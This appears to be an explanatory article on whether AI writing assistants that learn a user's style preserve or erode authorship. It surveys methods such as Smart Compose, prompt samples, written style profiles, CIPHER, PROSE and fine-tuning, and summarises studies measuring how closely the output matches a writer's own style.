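# Do AI writing assistants that learn a user's style preserve or erode human authorship?

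## What is the dispute about?

AI writing assistants are programs that correct, continue or compose text. Most now run on large language models, and a growing number adjust the model's output to match the user's style. Some people think this preserves authorship because it keeps the writer's voice in a text that a machine helped to make. Others think it erodes authorship because it gives writers text that convincingly passes for their own when they didn't write it.

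A large language model is a program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) when its predictions are wrong. The model learns grammar, the conventions of letter-writing and style from these examples rather than from programmed rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that a model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry can produce new verse in a similar style. To write a letter, the model adds one word or piece of a word at a time until the letter is done.

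Such a program also has a default style, which it uses when nobody asks for a particular one. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of how well models imitate ordinary people, describes a generic style that models pick up from web data and fall back on. In cover letters, it includes phrases like "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", an example from an experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026). The default style is also hard to override. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), six recent models seemed to keep their own wording preferences even when told to imitate a particular person.

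Style personalisation means adjusting a model's output to the way one person writes. The tool steers the model with a style profile, which is whatever it stores about that person's writing, such as samples of old texts, a written description of their tone, or model weights trained further on their work. "Learning your style" need not mean more than this. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced an everyday version, email drafts that match the tone and style of the user's earlier emails. It lists pulling relevant facts from the user's files and messages as a separate feature. The distinction matters because a record of how someone tends to phrase things contains nothing about what she wants to say to a friend today. Products don't always keep the two separate, though. Google's own account of the Gmail tool, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes both greetings and sign-offs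 and "what's going on in your life" among the things the system takes from past emails.

### Five meanings of "author"

A lot of the argument goes in circles because the word "author" bundles several things together. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes the modern author as a status that identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame for it, and anchors rights of ownership and recognition. For writing tools it helps to separate five things a person might mean:

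1. She produced the words.
2. She feels that the text is hers. Researchers call this psychological ownership.
3. She is the one named as author when the text goes out (declared authorship).
4. She is answerable for what it says.
5. She owns it in law.

"Producing the words" can mean writing them down or choosing them. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) considers defining the author as whoever wrote the text down, but quickly rejects this because Dostoevsky dictated some of his novels, and copying out the Bible doesn't make someone its author. Authorship depends on choosing the words. A program that types up a sentence a writer dictated therefore takes away none of her authorship, while a program that chooses the sentence takes away some, even if she types it herself.

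Psychological ownership is a feeling, and experimenters measure it by asking people about it. Zhang and colleagues asked writers about personal ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text. Feeling responsible differs from being answerable, which depends on what other people may hold a writer to, whether or not she feels it. Some professions make answerability a condition of being an author. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the main American association for computer scientists, which expects every author of a paper to know that it is being published and to share responsibility for it. The byline can also differ from what people feel. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), people felt less ownership of AI-written texts than of their own, yet mostly left the AI off when they named an author.

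A condolence letter from 1864 shows how far the five can separate. On 21 November that year, Abraham Lincoln sent a 139-word letter to Lydia Bixby, a Boston widow whom officials believed to have lost five sons in the Civil War. Admirers rank it with the Gettysburg Address. Some historians have long suspected that John Hay, the young secretary who handled much of the president's correspondence, wrote it. *Attributing the Bixby Letter using n-gram tracing* (Grieve, Chiang and colleagues) checked which man's known writings contained more of the letter's sequences of words and characters, and concluded that Hay wrote it. The evidence for Lincoln includes Hay's crediting the letter to him in the biography Hay co-wrote.

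If the attribution to Hay is right, Hay wrote the words and Lincoln was the declared author. Lincoln was also answerable for the letter, including its mistaken claim that Bixby had lost five sons, when she had lost two. We don't know whether Hay or Lincoln felt that the letter was his. Hay kept a copy in the scrapbooks where he recorded his own achievements, but those scrapbooks also held some of Lincoln's speeches. Legal ownership can be separate from writing the words too, as when a ghostwriter sells the rights to a memoir.

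In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman pointed out that the words we speak are often not our own. His scheme, as EMCA Wiki summarises it, distinguishes the "author", who selected the words, from the "principal", whose beliefs or sentiments they express. On the Hay theory, Hay was the author in this narrow sense and Lincoln the principal. Few people find that arrangement scandalous, so a critic of AI writing tools needs to show more than that somebody or something else chose the words.

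### The case on each side

Defenders of style personalisation argue that it preserves authorship because the style profile consists of, or derives from, the writer's own past work. If a draft has her dry humour and her short last sentences, that is because she wrote that way for years before the tool existed. Without the profile, the model returns to its default style, which is not neutral. If enough people accept that style, their texts grow more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Defenders see the profile as a way to counter this.

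Defenders also think style matters. Hal Daumé, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, says in TRAILS's *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026) that people express much about themselves through "not just what they say, but how they say it". Daumé gives apologies and wedding vows as examples of when this matters most.

Some people struggle to put thoughts into words at all. Without a personalised draft, they may send a shop-bought card or no letter. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding case, in which a researcher who uses a speech-generating device trained a model further on his own past communication and used its suggestions in everyday conversation over several months. He already speaks through a device, and if it is going to suggest phrases, there is an obvious case for making them resemble his own.

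Critics reply that style is only the surface of writing. The Cairo Review's *Hybrid Writing* argues that "style was never the core of authorship" and that the core is the intention behind a sentence and the thinking that led to it. Writing a letter involves many small decisions, such as what to mention, what to leave out, and whether a joke is safe, and people often discover what they think by making them. When an assistant writes the letter in the user's style, the assistant still makes those decisions.

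The critics' other point, specific to personalised tools, is that they conceal the assistant's contribution from the writer. A sentence in the assistant's default style tends to stand out in a personal letter, so the writer notices it and perhaps rewrites it. She has no such cue when the sentence sounds like her. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects this worry to implicit egotism, a psychological theory that people unconsciously prefer things they associate with themselves. If that applies here, she will accept sentences she would have questioned from a stranger.

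Both sides can agree that the tool imitates well. Better imitation will probably not settle the dispute, because it strengthens both arguments. The more a draft sounds like the writer, the more of her voice has survived, and the less likely she is to notice a choice she did not make. The two sides also, to a fair extent, mean different things by authorship. Defenders mostly mean that the words have the writer's character and feel like hers, while critics mostly mean that she did the choosing.

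The dispute is more likely to be about endorsement, meaning the writer's judgement, after reading a text, that it says what she means in a way she accepts as her own. The defenders' case depends on that judgement being sound. Critics suspect that a familiar tone can lead her to endorse a text without reading it closely.

### Four ways to write one letter

"Using AI to write" can describe very different activities. Suppose Ruth has to write to an old friend whose husband has died, and her assistant has learned her style from ten years of her emails. She could use the assistant in at least four ways.

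In the corrected draft, Ruth writes the whole letter, and the tool fixes the spelling and untangles one sentence. Because of the profile, it leaves alone her habit of starting sentences with "And", which an ordinary checker might flag.

Ruth is writing with an assistant that offers sentences. She gets as far as "I keep thinking about", stops, and asks for help. A single sentence appears in grey, which she can take, change or ignore. Zhang and colleagues built an editor that works much like this, offering one short suggestion at a time and only on request.

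For the drafted letter, Ruth types some bullet points: so sorry, the summers at the lake, he taught my son to fish, will visit in March. The tool returns three paragraphs in her style, which she reads and edits. The memories and the promise to visit are hers, but the order, the emphasis and the linking phrases came from the model. The model may also have added a line about how those summers got her through a hard time, which wasn't in her bullet points and may or may not be true.

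The skimmed reply is the extreme case. The friend emails Ruth the news, the tool composes an answer from that email and her profile, and it sends the answer after Ruth glances at it on her phone. Ruth has supplied her past writing and has not objected to the draft. Gmail's suggested replies, which according to Fortune can now match a user's tone and style, already do the composing.

Ruth's name is at the foot of all four letters, and her friend will take each of them as coming from her. The letters differ in who chose the words and how closely Ruth read them, and these two things need not change together. If she accepts every sentence the assistant suggests, she may end up with less of her own wording than if she had started from a full draft and rewritten most of it.

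### Why studies of ordinary assistants are not enough

Much of the evidence that people quote in this dispute comes from assistants with no style profile. Applying those results to assistants that learn a user's style is sometimes harmless. For example, we can probably learn most of what we need to know about Ruth's corrected draft from an experiment on spelling correction. But a style profile changes how foreign the machine's words seem to the person reading them, which is what the dispute is about. A writer who disowns a paragraph in the default style might happily claim one in her own. That could mean that the tool has served her better, or that she has stopped checking.

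Personalisation may not simply weaken the effects of an ordinary writing assistant. When Zhang and colleagues gave half of their 176 participants suggestions fitted to a sample of each person's writing, that half felt more ownership of the result but also took in more machine-written text. Defenders of personalisation can cite the increase in ownership, and critics can cite the increase in machine-written text. An experiment that tested only an ordinary assistant would have shown neither change. Personalisation may also affect readers' reactions. In an interview from the University of Michigan School of Information, a researcher reports that further training on an author's work shifted even expert readers' preferences towards the machine's prose.

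Studies of personalised assistants also need careful reading, because they personalise different things. Qin and colleagues found that personalisation lowered people's sense of ownership, but their tool personalised content rather than style, building its suggestions from passages that participants had highlighted while reading source articles. The finding is therefore not evidence for or against style profiles, although it seems to contradict Zhang's result. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* is more awkward for defenders of style-learning assistants, because it did test personalised text and found no gain in ownership.

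Profiles also draw on different amounts of writing. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave their assistant a 200-word sample from each professional writer, whereas Ruth's has ten years of email. Their results may therefore understate how well her tool can imitate her, and so understate both the benefit that defenders hope for and the concealment that critics fear.

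## How does an assistant learn a person's writing style?

Several years before chatbots became popular, Gmail's Smart Compose feature was suggesting how to finish a sentence as the user typed, in something like the user's own words. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gmail Smart Compose* that the suggestions come from two models. Google trained a general model on about 8 billion English emails and a small model for each user on the emails that person had sent in the past few months. The small model is an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often each word has followed the few words before it.

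For every possible next word, Smart Compose blends the two models' probabilities:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(general)

The weight α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the user's own habits count. Suppose Ruth has typed "see you at the", and the general model gives "meeting" a probability of 0.20 and "lake" 0.01, while Ruth's own model gives "meeting" 0.02 and "lake" 0.50. With α at 0.4, "lake" scores 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.206 and "meeting" scores 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.128, so Gmail suggests "lake". If α were below about 0.28, it would suggest "meeting".

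Google tried eleven values of α on real users' data, and the suggestions most often matched what people wrote when α was 0.4. After the launch, users accepted suggestions about 6% more often, in relative terms.

In one example from a test account, the text "Will this work for sm" led the general model to suggest "small group?", the small personal model to suggest "smartcompose." and the blend of the two to suggest "smartcompose?". The blend took the word from the personal model and apparently took the question mark from the general one. But "smartcompose" is a project name and has nothing to do with style. A table of word counts can't separate how a person writes from what she writes about. It also covers only a few words at a time, so it can't represent longer habits, such as how she builds a paragraph.

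### Samples in the prompt

Large language models can imitate a passage in their prompt, so a newer assistant doesn't need to train a model on the user's writing. It can store some of the user's old texts unedited and paste a few of them in front of each request as in-context examples. It has to include them every time because the model's weights don't change.

The instructions that go with the samples can be very short. In one prompt, Gupta and Ishihara just told the model to learn the writing style from a person's Amazon reviews and write a new review. In their longer prompt, they named features to imitate (sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone) and banned copying sentences from the samples.

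More samples don't always help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author and reports the best results with five. It suggests that further excerpts add little information about style and may make the prompt too long for the model to use well.

The main weakness of this method is that nobody can see what the model has taken from the samples. It might pick up Ruth's short sentences, or the fact that three of her five emails were about trains. If the result sounds wrong, she can swap the samples and try again, but she has no description of her style to correct.

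### Choosing which samples to use

Ruth has ten years of email, and perhaps five of those emails will go into the prompt. Many tools choose them by retrieval, searching her archive for the texts most relevant to the new task. The tool converts each old email into a list of numbers, so that emails with similar content get similar lists. It then converts the new request the same way and picks the emails with the closest lists.

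*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini et al., 2026) compared two ways of choosing examples of a person's writing for a language model: the four texts closest to the task, or four at random. Three models wrote scientific abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, and each result was scored on how much wording it shared with what the person had really written. The closest texts led to more shared wording in all 27 comparisons. Some of that probably reflects shared subject matter, because two abstracts about network traffic will have words in common whoever wrote them. When a language model rated the same outputs for style on a five-point scale, using the closest texts raised the score by 0.02 to 0.26 points. Retrieval therefore clearly helps with content and slightly with style.

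Retrieval can also bring back too much. For Ruth's condolence letter, the search would probably find earlier condolence letters, which have the right tone but also contain sentences she wrote to somebody else about another death. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) report a similar problem with an email assistant they built. Adding retrieval to a model already trained on a user's emails made its output less accurate on average, and individual examples suggested it was reusing old emails too heavily. They addressed this by including retrieved emails in training too, so that the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

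### A style profile in words

Another option is to have the model describe the user's style and store the description. Patel and colleagues do this with a form that covers 28 aspects of style, including hedging, punctuation and how the writer ends an argument. For each aspect, the model describes the writer's pattern and quotes evidence from four samples. For most aspects, it also lists habits to avoid. If the samples contain no evidence for an aspect, it should write "not observable from samples".

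One of their profiles describes a computer scientist from four abstracts. It predicts sentences averaging 24 words, the order problem, method, evaluation, results, and passive phrases such as "is carried out using". A fifth abstract by the same person, which the model was not given, follows that order, averages 25.5 words a sentence and contains that exact phrase. It also uses "we propose" and "we derive", although the profile describes an impersonal writer who avoids the first person.

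The full profile contains mistakes. It quotes "We previously showed" as evidence for "no personal pronouns". It lists dashes under formatting, but the author never typed them; they separated the samples in the prompt. It also gives the wrong word count for both sentences it quotes to show sentence length. A reader could catch these errors in a few minutes, which is probably the best argument for keeping a profile in words.

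The argument that a profile improves quality is weaker. When Patel and colleagues had the models write from the profile alone, without the samples, the results were worse than their full method's in all 27 comparisons. The profile enforced layout well but lost the writer's vocabulary. Their full method therefore drafts from the samples and uses the profile only for revision. The model revises its draft against the profile, scores it on five criteria such as tone and sentence structure, and then improves the lowest-scoring areas. Even so, a single prompt to study the samples silently and imitate them came close to the full method.

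### An invented example

The emails, profile and outputs here are an illustration and do not come from a real tool. Ruth has sent one email to a neighbour and one to her sister:

> Hello Tom,
> The gate works again. And it only took three of us and a borrowed drill. Come and admire it.
> R.

> Hello Jean,
> Train gets in at 4.10. And yes, I have packed a coat this time. No need to meet me.
> R.

A tool might extract this profile:

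| Aspect | Pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hello" and a first name | "Hello Tom", "Hello Jean" |
| Sign-off | One initial | "R." |
| Sentence length | About six words on average | "Come and admire it." |
| Formality | Informal, without exclamation marks | "And yes" |
| Structure | News, then a dry aside starting with "And", then a short ending | "And yes, I have packed a coat this time." |

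Ruth now asks the tool for a line telling her bereaved friend that she will visit in March. Without the profile, it writes, "I just wanted to let you know that I would love to come and visit you in March, if that works for you." With the profile, it writes, "I'll come in March. And I promise to pack a coat."

The second version sounds much more like Ruth. It has her sentence length, her informality and her "And". It also has a joke that belongs to her sister, who teased her about the coat. The joke might puzzle a friend who has just lost her husband. The profile records that Ruth makes dry asides, but it doesn't record when she would hold one back.

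It also misses her reasons. Suppose Ruth told Jean not to meet the train because Jean has a bad knee and would have driven to the station anyway. The tool records this as a short ending. A tool with a larger archive, such as ten years of email, might find a mention of the knee and could connect the two. But the sentence itself doesn't show that Ruth was looking after her sister.

### Learning from what the user writes and changes

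An assistant can update its profile of a user's style while the user works. In *GhostWriter* (2024), Yeh, Ramos and colleagues describe an experimental editor that does this. After every 100 new characters, a language model drafts a new description of the document's tone, voice, word choice, sentence structure and paragraph structure. The model then rates how much the new description differs from the old one, from 0 to 10. The editor replaces the old description only if the rating is above the researchers' chosen threshold of 3.

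The user can also edit the description directly, lock it, or go back to an earlier version. She can highlight a passage, mark it as liked or disliked, and add a reason. GhostWriter uses summaries of these marks when it generates text. GhostWriter starts from a generic style, so it has a style to use before she has written much.

This design has two problems. GhostWriter keeps only one style at a time, although most people write differently to their boss than to their sister. The document it analyses also includes any generated text the user has inserted, so its description of the user's style may partly reflect the tool's own output. The same could happen with any assistant that learns from sent mail, once that mail includes drafts the assistant wrote.

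Other tools learn from a user's corrections. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called CIPHER. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. If the user changes a lot, a language model describes the preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points" or "more informal". CIPHER stores that preference with a numerical summary of the task. For the next task, it finds the preferences stored for the most similar earlier tasks, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

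Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 tasks. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, its best versions cut editing by 31% for article summaries and 73% for emails. The comparison methods that learned a single preference for every kind of article did worse on summaries than the assistant that learned nothing, which supports the worry about GhostWriter's single style. However, the "user" in these tests was the language model GPT-4, editing according to preferences the researchers had assigned it.

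CIPHER also treats few or no edits as approval, and stores the preference it has just used as correct for that task. This makes sense when the user has read the draft carefully. But if Ruth glances at a reply on her phone and sends it, CIPHER would still count that as confirmation that the preference matches how she writes.

Researchers at Apple and the University of Colorado had a related concern. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, argue that editing a machine's draft unduly influences what the user writes, so the edited text is a poor guide to her style. Their method, PROSE, learns instead from texts that the user writes without help. It works like this:

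1. The model attempts a task that the user has already done, following its current description of her preferences.
2. It compares its attempt with her text and changes the description to reduce the differences.
3. It tries again with the new description, for up to five rounds.
4. It splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against her other relevant texts. PROSE deletes the parts that those texts don't support.

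PROSE then stores the task, her text and the surviving preferences. To write something new, it retrieves up to three relevant earlier texts and puts the preferences learned from them into the prompt.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also made a test set called PLUME, in which an assistant writes emails and summarises articles for users with known preferences. They scored each method by how well its output followed those preferences. On a scale where 0 is the score with no information about the user and 100 is the score with the user's true preferences in the prompt, PROSE averaged about 73 across four language models, and CIPHER about 40. 9to5Mac's *Apple explores new technique to make AI better match users’ writing styles* (2025) reported this 33-point gap as the main result. But pasting in the user's old texts scored about 84. PROSE scored slightly higher than this method only with GPT-4o,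 the strongest of the four models. Combining PROSE with the old texts scored highest, at about 88.

PLUME's users are also simulated, this time by GPT-4o, and their preferences are deliberately unlike a model's default style, such as writing in the style of a tweet or being "sharply critical". These are much easier to notice than a tendency to start sentences with "And". In a small check, 16 people chose the combined method over pasted samples in about 69% of comparisons, but they were judging text written for the simulated users. PLUME is decent evidence that a model can work out an instruction from examples of someone following it, but weaker evidence that it can describe a real person's style.

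### Training a model on one person's writing

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Panza, the email assistant from Nicolicioiu and colleagues, needs training pairs of instructions and emails. People's archives contain only the emails, so Panza uses a language model to read each old email and write an instruction that might have produced it, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday." It then trains the model to produce the user's real email from that instruction. Afterwards, the user types a short request and gets a draft, with or without retrieved emails in the prompt.

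When Panza was trained on only 75 to 100 emails, its drafts shared about as much wording with the user's real emails as when it was trained on the full archive. Training usually takes under an hour, and the finished model can run on a laptop, so the emails never have to leave the user's machine.

Many systems also avoid retraining the whole model. They freeze its weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, a common kind of adapter replaces it with

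W′ = W + s × B × A

where B and A are two much thinner tables and s controls the strength of the change. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With B at 1,000 by 8 and A at 8 by 1,000, the adapter holds 16,000. A company could store one of these for each user and keep a single copy of the large model.

Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, used adapters of this kind to turn machine-edited prose back into one scientist's own. Three language models paraphrased 487 paragraphs from the scientist's papers, and software deliberately worsened some of the results, for instance by changing "use" to "utilize". The adapter then learned to recover the original paragraphs. It was better at removing machine-like phrases than at restoring a personal style, and the text moved hardly any closer to the scientist's own on measures such as sentence length and punctuation. One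 reason may be that some of the training papers were co-authored, so the "personal" style already belonged to several people. Removing the default style from a text and adding a particular person's style seem to be separate tasks, and a writer could easily mistake one for the other.

Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning also gets expensive with millions of users, and that changing a model's weights can invalidate the safety testing done before its release.

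### What users can see and change

Any of these methods could produce Gmail's style-matched drafts, but the method matters to the user because it limits what she can check. If the tool stores samples, she could look through them and remove one. If it stores a written description, she could read and correct it, as GhostWriter allows. If it stores trained weights, she could delete them all, but she couldn't read them, and removing the influence of one email would normally mean retraining without it.

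Assistants also differ in how they get a user's writing. Panza users have to export their emails and start the training themselves. Gmail already holds its users' sent mail, so Smart Compose could build its personal models without anyone choosing samples. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues think methods like theirs should run only with the user's explicit consent, since inferring someone's preferences can invade their privacy. Patel and colleagues say a style profile should count as personal data because it collects a person's signature phrases and sign-offs in one place.

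Since July 2023, ChatGPT has let users write custom instructions that it takes into account when it answers. This method involves no hidden profile, so the user knows exactly what the instructions contain and can change them whenever she likes. But she can only describe habits she has noticed, and she may not know how often she starts a sentence with "And".

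## How close does the output come to the writer's own style?

Researchers who test imitation mostly rely on automatic measures. Some count features that people picked in advance, such as pronouns, punctuation marks, or sentences that start with "And". Others use a model that has learned from examples which features distinguish one writer from another.

### Measuring style

In authorship attribution, researchers train a program on texts by a group of known writers, give it a new text, and see which writer it picks. If the new text is a machine's imitation of one of these writers and the program picks that writer, the imitation has worked. Many tests only require the writer to be among the program's top five guesses.

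Authorship verification needs only two texts. The program compares them and gives a yes or no answer to whether the same person wrote both.

Researchers can also convert each text into a style embedding, a list of numbers that places texts by the same writer near each other. One embedding model, LUAR-MUD, turns any text into 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts, so that posts by the same user would get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

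similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The result is a style similarity score, where 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. Some researchers instead report a distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

Gupta and Ishihara tested LUAR-MUD on reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. Two reviews by the same customer were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different customers were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pairs. When one pair of each kind was compared, the same-author pair was closer together about 96% of the time. No customer had two reviews in the same product category, so shared subject matter can't explain much of this.

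### When topic looks like style

That precaution matters because each person tends to write about the same topics. If one reporter covers oil prices and another covers tennis, a program can tell their articles apart by subject without learning anything about how they write.

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested how well language models imitate the style of everyday authors. The researchers collected news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blog posts by about 400 people, and had a language model summarise each text. They gave the summary and five of the author's other texts to one of six other models, and asked it to write a new text in the author's style. A verification program then compared the result with the original. For comparison, the researchers also gave four of the models the summary alone. The table gives the share of imitations that the program accepted as the author's work.

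| Kind of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

Models given five samples of a journalist's writing produced imitations that a program rated as almost perfect, and they did nearly as well with no samples. The ratings probably reflected mostly subject matter, since the imitations and the originals covered the same facts.

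Samples made a bigger difference for email, where they cut failures from about 15% to 4%. They also helped with blogs, but the program still rejected about four in five imitations. It was right 91% of the time on blog posts that people had written, so the rejections weren't simply because it was bad at judging blogs. Imitations written with samples did better in the line-up test, where the real blogger was among the program's top five guesses, out of 100 people, for 38–44% of them.

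Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly improved the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse, cutting the top-five attribution rate for email from 69% to 36%. Patel and colleagues had found that samples on a similar topic improved the output, but they mainly measured shared wording. Both findings could be right, since earlier condolence letters would give a model suitable phrases for Ruth's letter but show it only a narrow part of how she writes.

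### What newer models can do

The models in that study included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their makers have since replaced. Two tests from 2026 used newer models, and their results seem at first to conflict.

The more favourable one is by Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*. They reused data from an experiment in which 81 people wrote short personal texts, such as thank-you letters, condolences and wedding vows. Each person had written two texts without help. The researchers gave a model one of these as a sample, along with the person's notes for a different writing task, and asked it for a draft. They then used LUAR-MUD to compare the draft with the person's other unaided text, which the model had not seen.

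| Text | Average similarity to the person's other unaided text |
|---|---|
| Draft by an older model, o4-mini, with no sample | 0.498 |
| Draft by Claude Opus 4.7, with one sample | 0.643 |
| Draft by GPT-5.5, with one sample | 0.649 |
| The person's own unaided writing | 0.701 |

The gap between the generic draft and the person's own writing is 0.701 − 0.498 = 0.203. Opus closed 71% of that gap (0.145), and GPT-5.5 closed slightly more. Both models came closer to the person's own writing than people did by editing the generic draft.

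Maier and colleagues did not include drafts based on someone else's writing sample, so some of the improvement may come from newer models sounding less mechanical than o4-mini, rather than from sounding more like a particular writer.

In a harder test, Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three of a customer's Amazon reviews and had each model write a review in a new product category. An imitation passed only if it fell within the 0.265 dividing line. For five of the six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, between 0% and 2.5% of imitations passed.

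Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at 32.5%, but it copied heavily. With the shorter prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sample. The researchers found 58 such matches when they compared one half of the customers' own reviews with the other half. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced its number to 690. It also copied sentences with small substitutions, changing "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" to "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Copied sentences score well on a style embedding because they are the writer's own, but they aren't much use to her if she wrote them about something else.

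The two tests found more similar distances than their main results suggest. In the first test, the Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 drafts averaged about 0.35 to 0.36 when their scores are converted to distances. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.37 to 0.38 in the second. But the tests defined success differently. Maier and colleagues measured progress away from a generic draft, while Gupta and Ishihara asked whether the text could pass as the same person's work. By the second standard, the average pair of unaided texts in the first test would also fail, at a distance of 0.299. Those texts were much shorter than the Amazon reviews, which probably makes the measure less reliable.

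A classifier could also still recognise the more successful imitations. Maier and colleagues trained a simple one to separate human texts from machine drafts, and tested it on people whose writing it had not seen. Given one text of each kind, it would rank the machine's as more machine-like about 95% of the time for Opus and 93% for GPT-5.5. Length alone would give 88% for GPT-5.5, so most of that result has little to do with style. Length was almost useless for Opus, so the classifier must have relied on something in the writing itself.

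On this evidence, a current model with a sample or two of a person's writing in its prompt can get much closer to that person's style than a generic draft does, but it usually can't produce a text that would pass as that person's own on a good automatic measure. Companies have released stronger models since both tests, so the gap may have narrowed. But Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 customers whose reviews were most consistent, and they found that consistency made people easier to imitate. Someone who writes very differently to her boss and her sister would probably be harder to imitate.

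### Fine-tuning on a novelist's books

The strongest evidence for good imitation comes from fine-tuned models judged by human readers rather than by embeddings. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Both received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and details of what the passage should contain.

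Readers then compared a human imitation with an AI imitation, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its voice. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

When the researchers only prompted the AI, the expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations (odds ratio 0.16 for style). After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the imitated authors, the experts preferred the AI's imitations (odds ratio 8.16).

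An odds ratio of 8.16 here means that readers chose the AI's passage in about 74% of comparisons, not in eight out of nine. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI's passage 74% of the time, the odds for the AI are 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds for the human are 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 8.1. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 0.16 means that readers chose the AI's passage about 29% of the time, and a ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

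The general readers had no clear preference on style when the models worked from prompts (1.06). After fine-tuning, they chose the AI about 80% of the time (16.65). They agreed with one another much less than the experts did, so their individual judgements of style are less reliable.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no verbatim text from the training books in the fine-tuned passages, so the result doesn't seem to depend on copying.

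The AI was competing with other imitators, however, not with the novelists. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a talented young writer at imitating Margaret Atwood, but it doesn't show that the model writes as Atwood does. The contest was also uneven by the end, because the model had trained on everything the author had published and the human writers had seen 20 excerpts.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is a follow-up on how the judges made their choices. It reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and the AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures are not really independent confirmation, because the paper describes the same contest between 28 writers and three models over 50 authors. It also reports from interviews that many of the writers lost confidence in their own taste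 after learning that they had chosen AI passages. Some began to place the value of writing in process and intention rather than in the quality of the result, which is close to what critics of style personalisation already believe.

### Why Ruth is not Margaret Atwood

These results may not apply to ordinary users, most obviously because they have much less text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that authors with more training text did not get better imitations. But at the study's price of $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), even the cheapest model must have processed nearly 900,000 tokens, which is several novels' worth. Ten novels may therefore be no better than four, but we can't infer from this how well a model would imitate someone from 100 emails.

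The researchers also chose novelists known for a distinctive voice. Editors had polished their prose, and each book kept the same style for hundreds of pages. General-purpose models may have learned something about these novelists before any fine-tuning, either from their books or from reviews and essays about them. An ordinary person's writing habits are subtler and change with the recipient, and a model has probably learned nothing about them in advance.

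There is less evidence from ordinary writers, and it is more mixed. Panza did well with fewer than 100 emails, while Chakravorty's adapter hardly picked up its scientist's personal style. Nobody has run a test like the Atwood contest for someone like Ruth, with her friends as judges.

### The default style

If a tool doesn't fully match the writer's own style, its output partly reflects the model's default style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes people's prose. The researchers used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three recent models to compare each model's revision with the student's.

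When asked for a general revision, models without a style profile cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. The students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, the models still removed 31–56% of the pronouns.

One student wrote that self-driving cars might sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". When a model expanded the essay, this became "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality". The new version drops the film reference and no longer sounds like a particular person talking.

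Another student ended by saying that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar deleted "perhaps". It's hard to say whether that changed her style or her meaning. A style profile might record hedging as a habit, but the student was also telling readers how sure she was.

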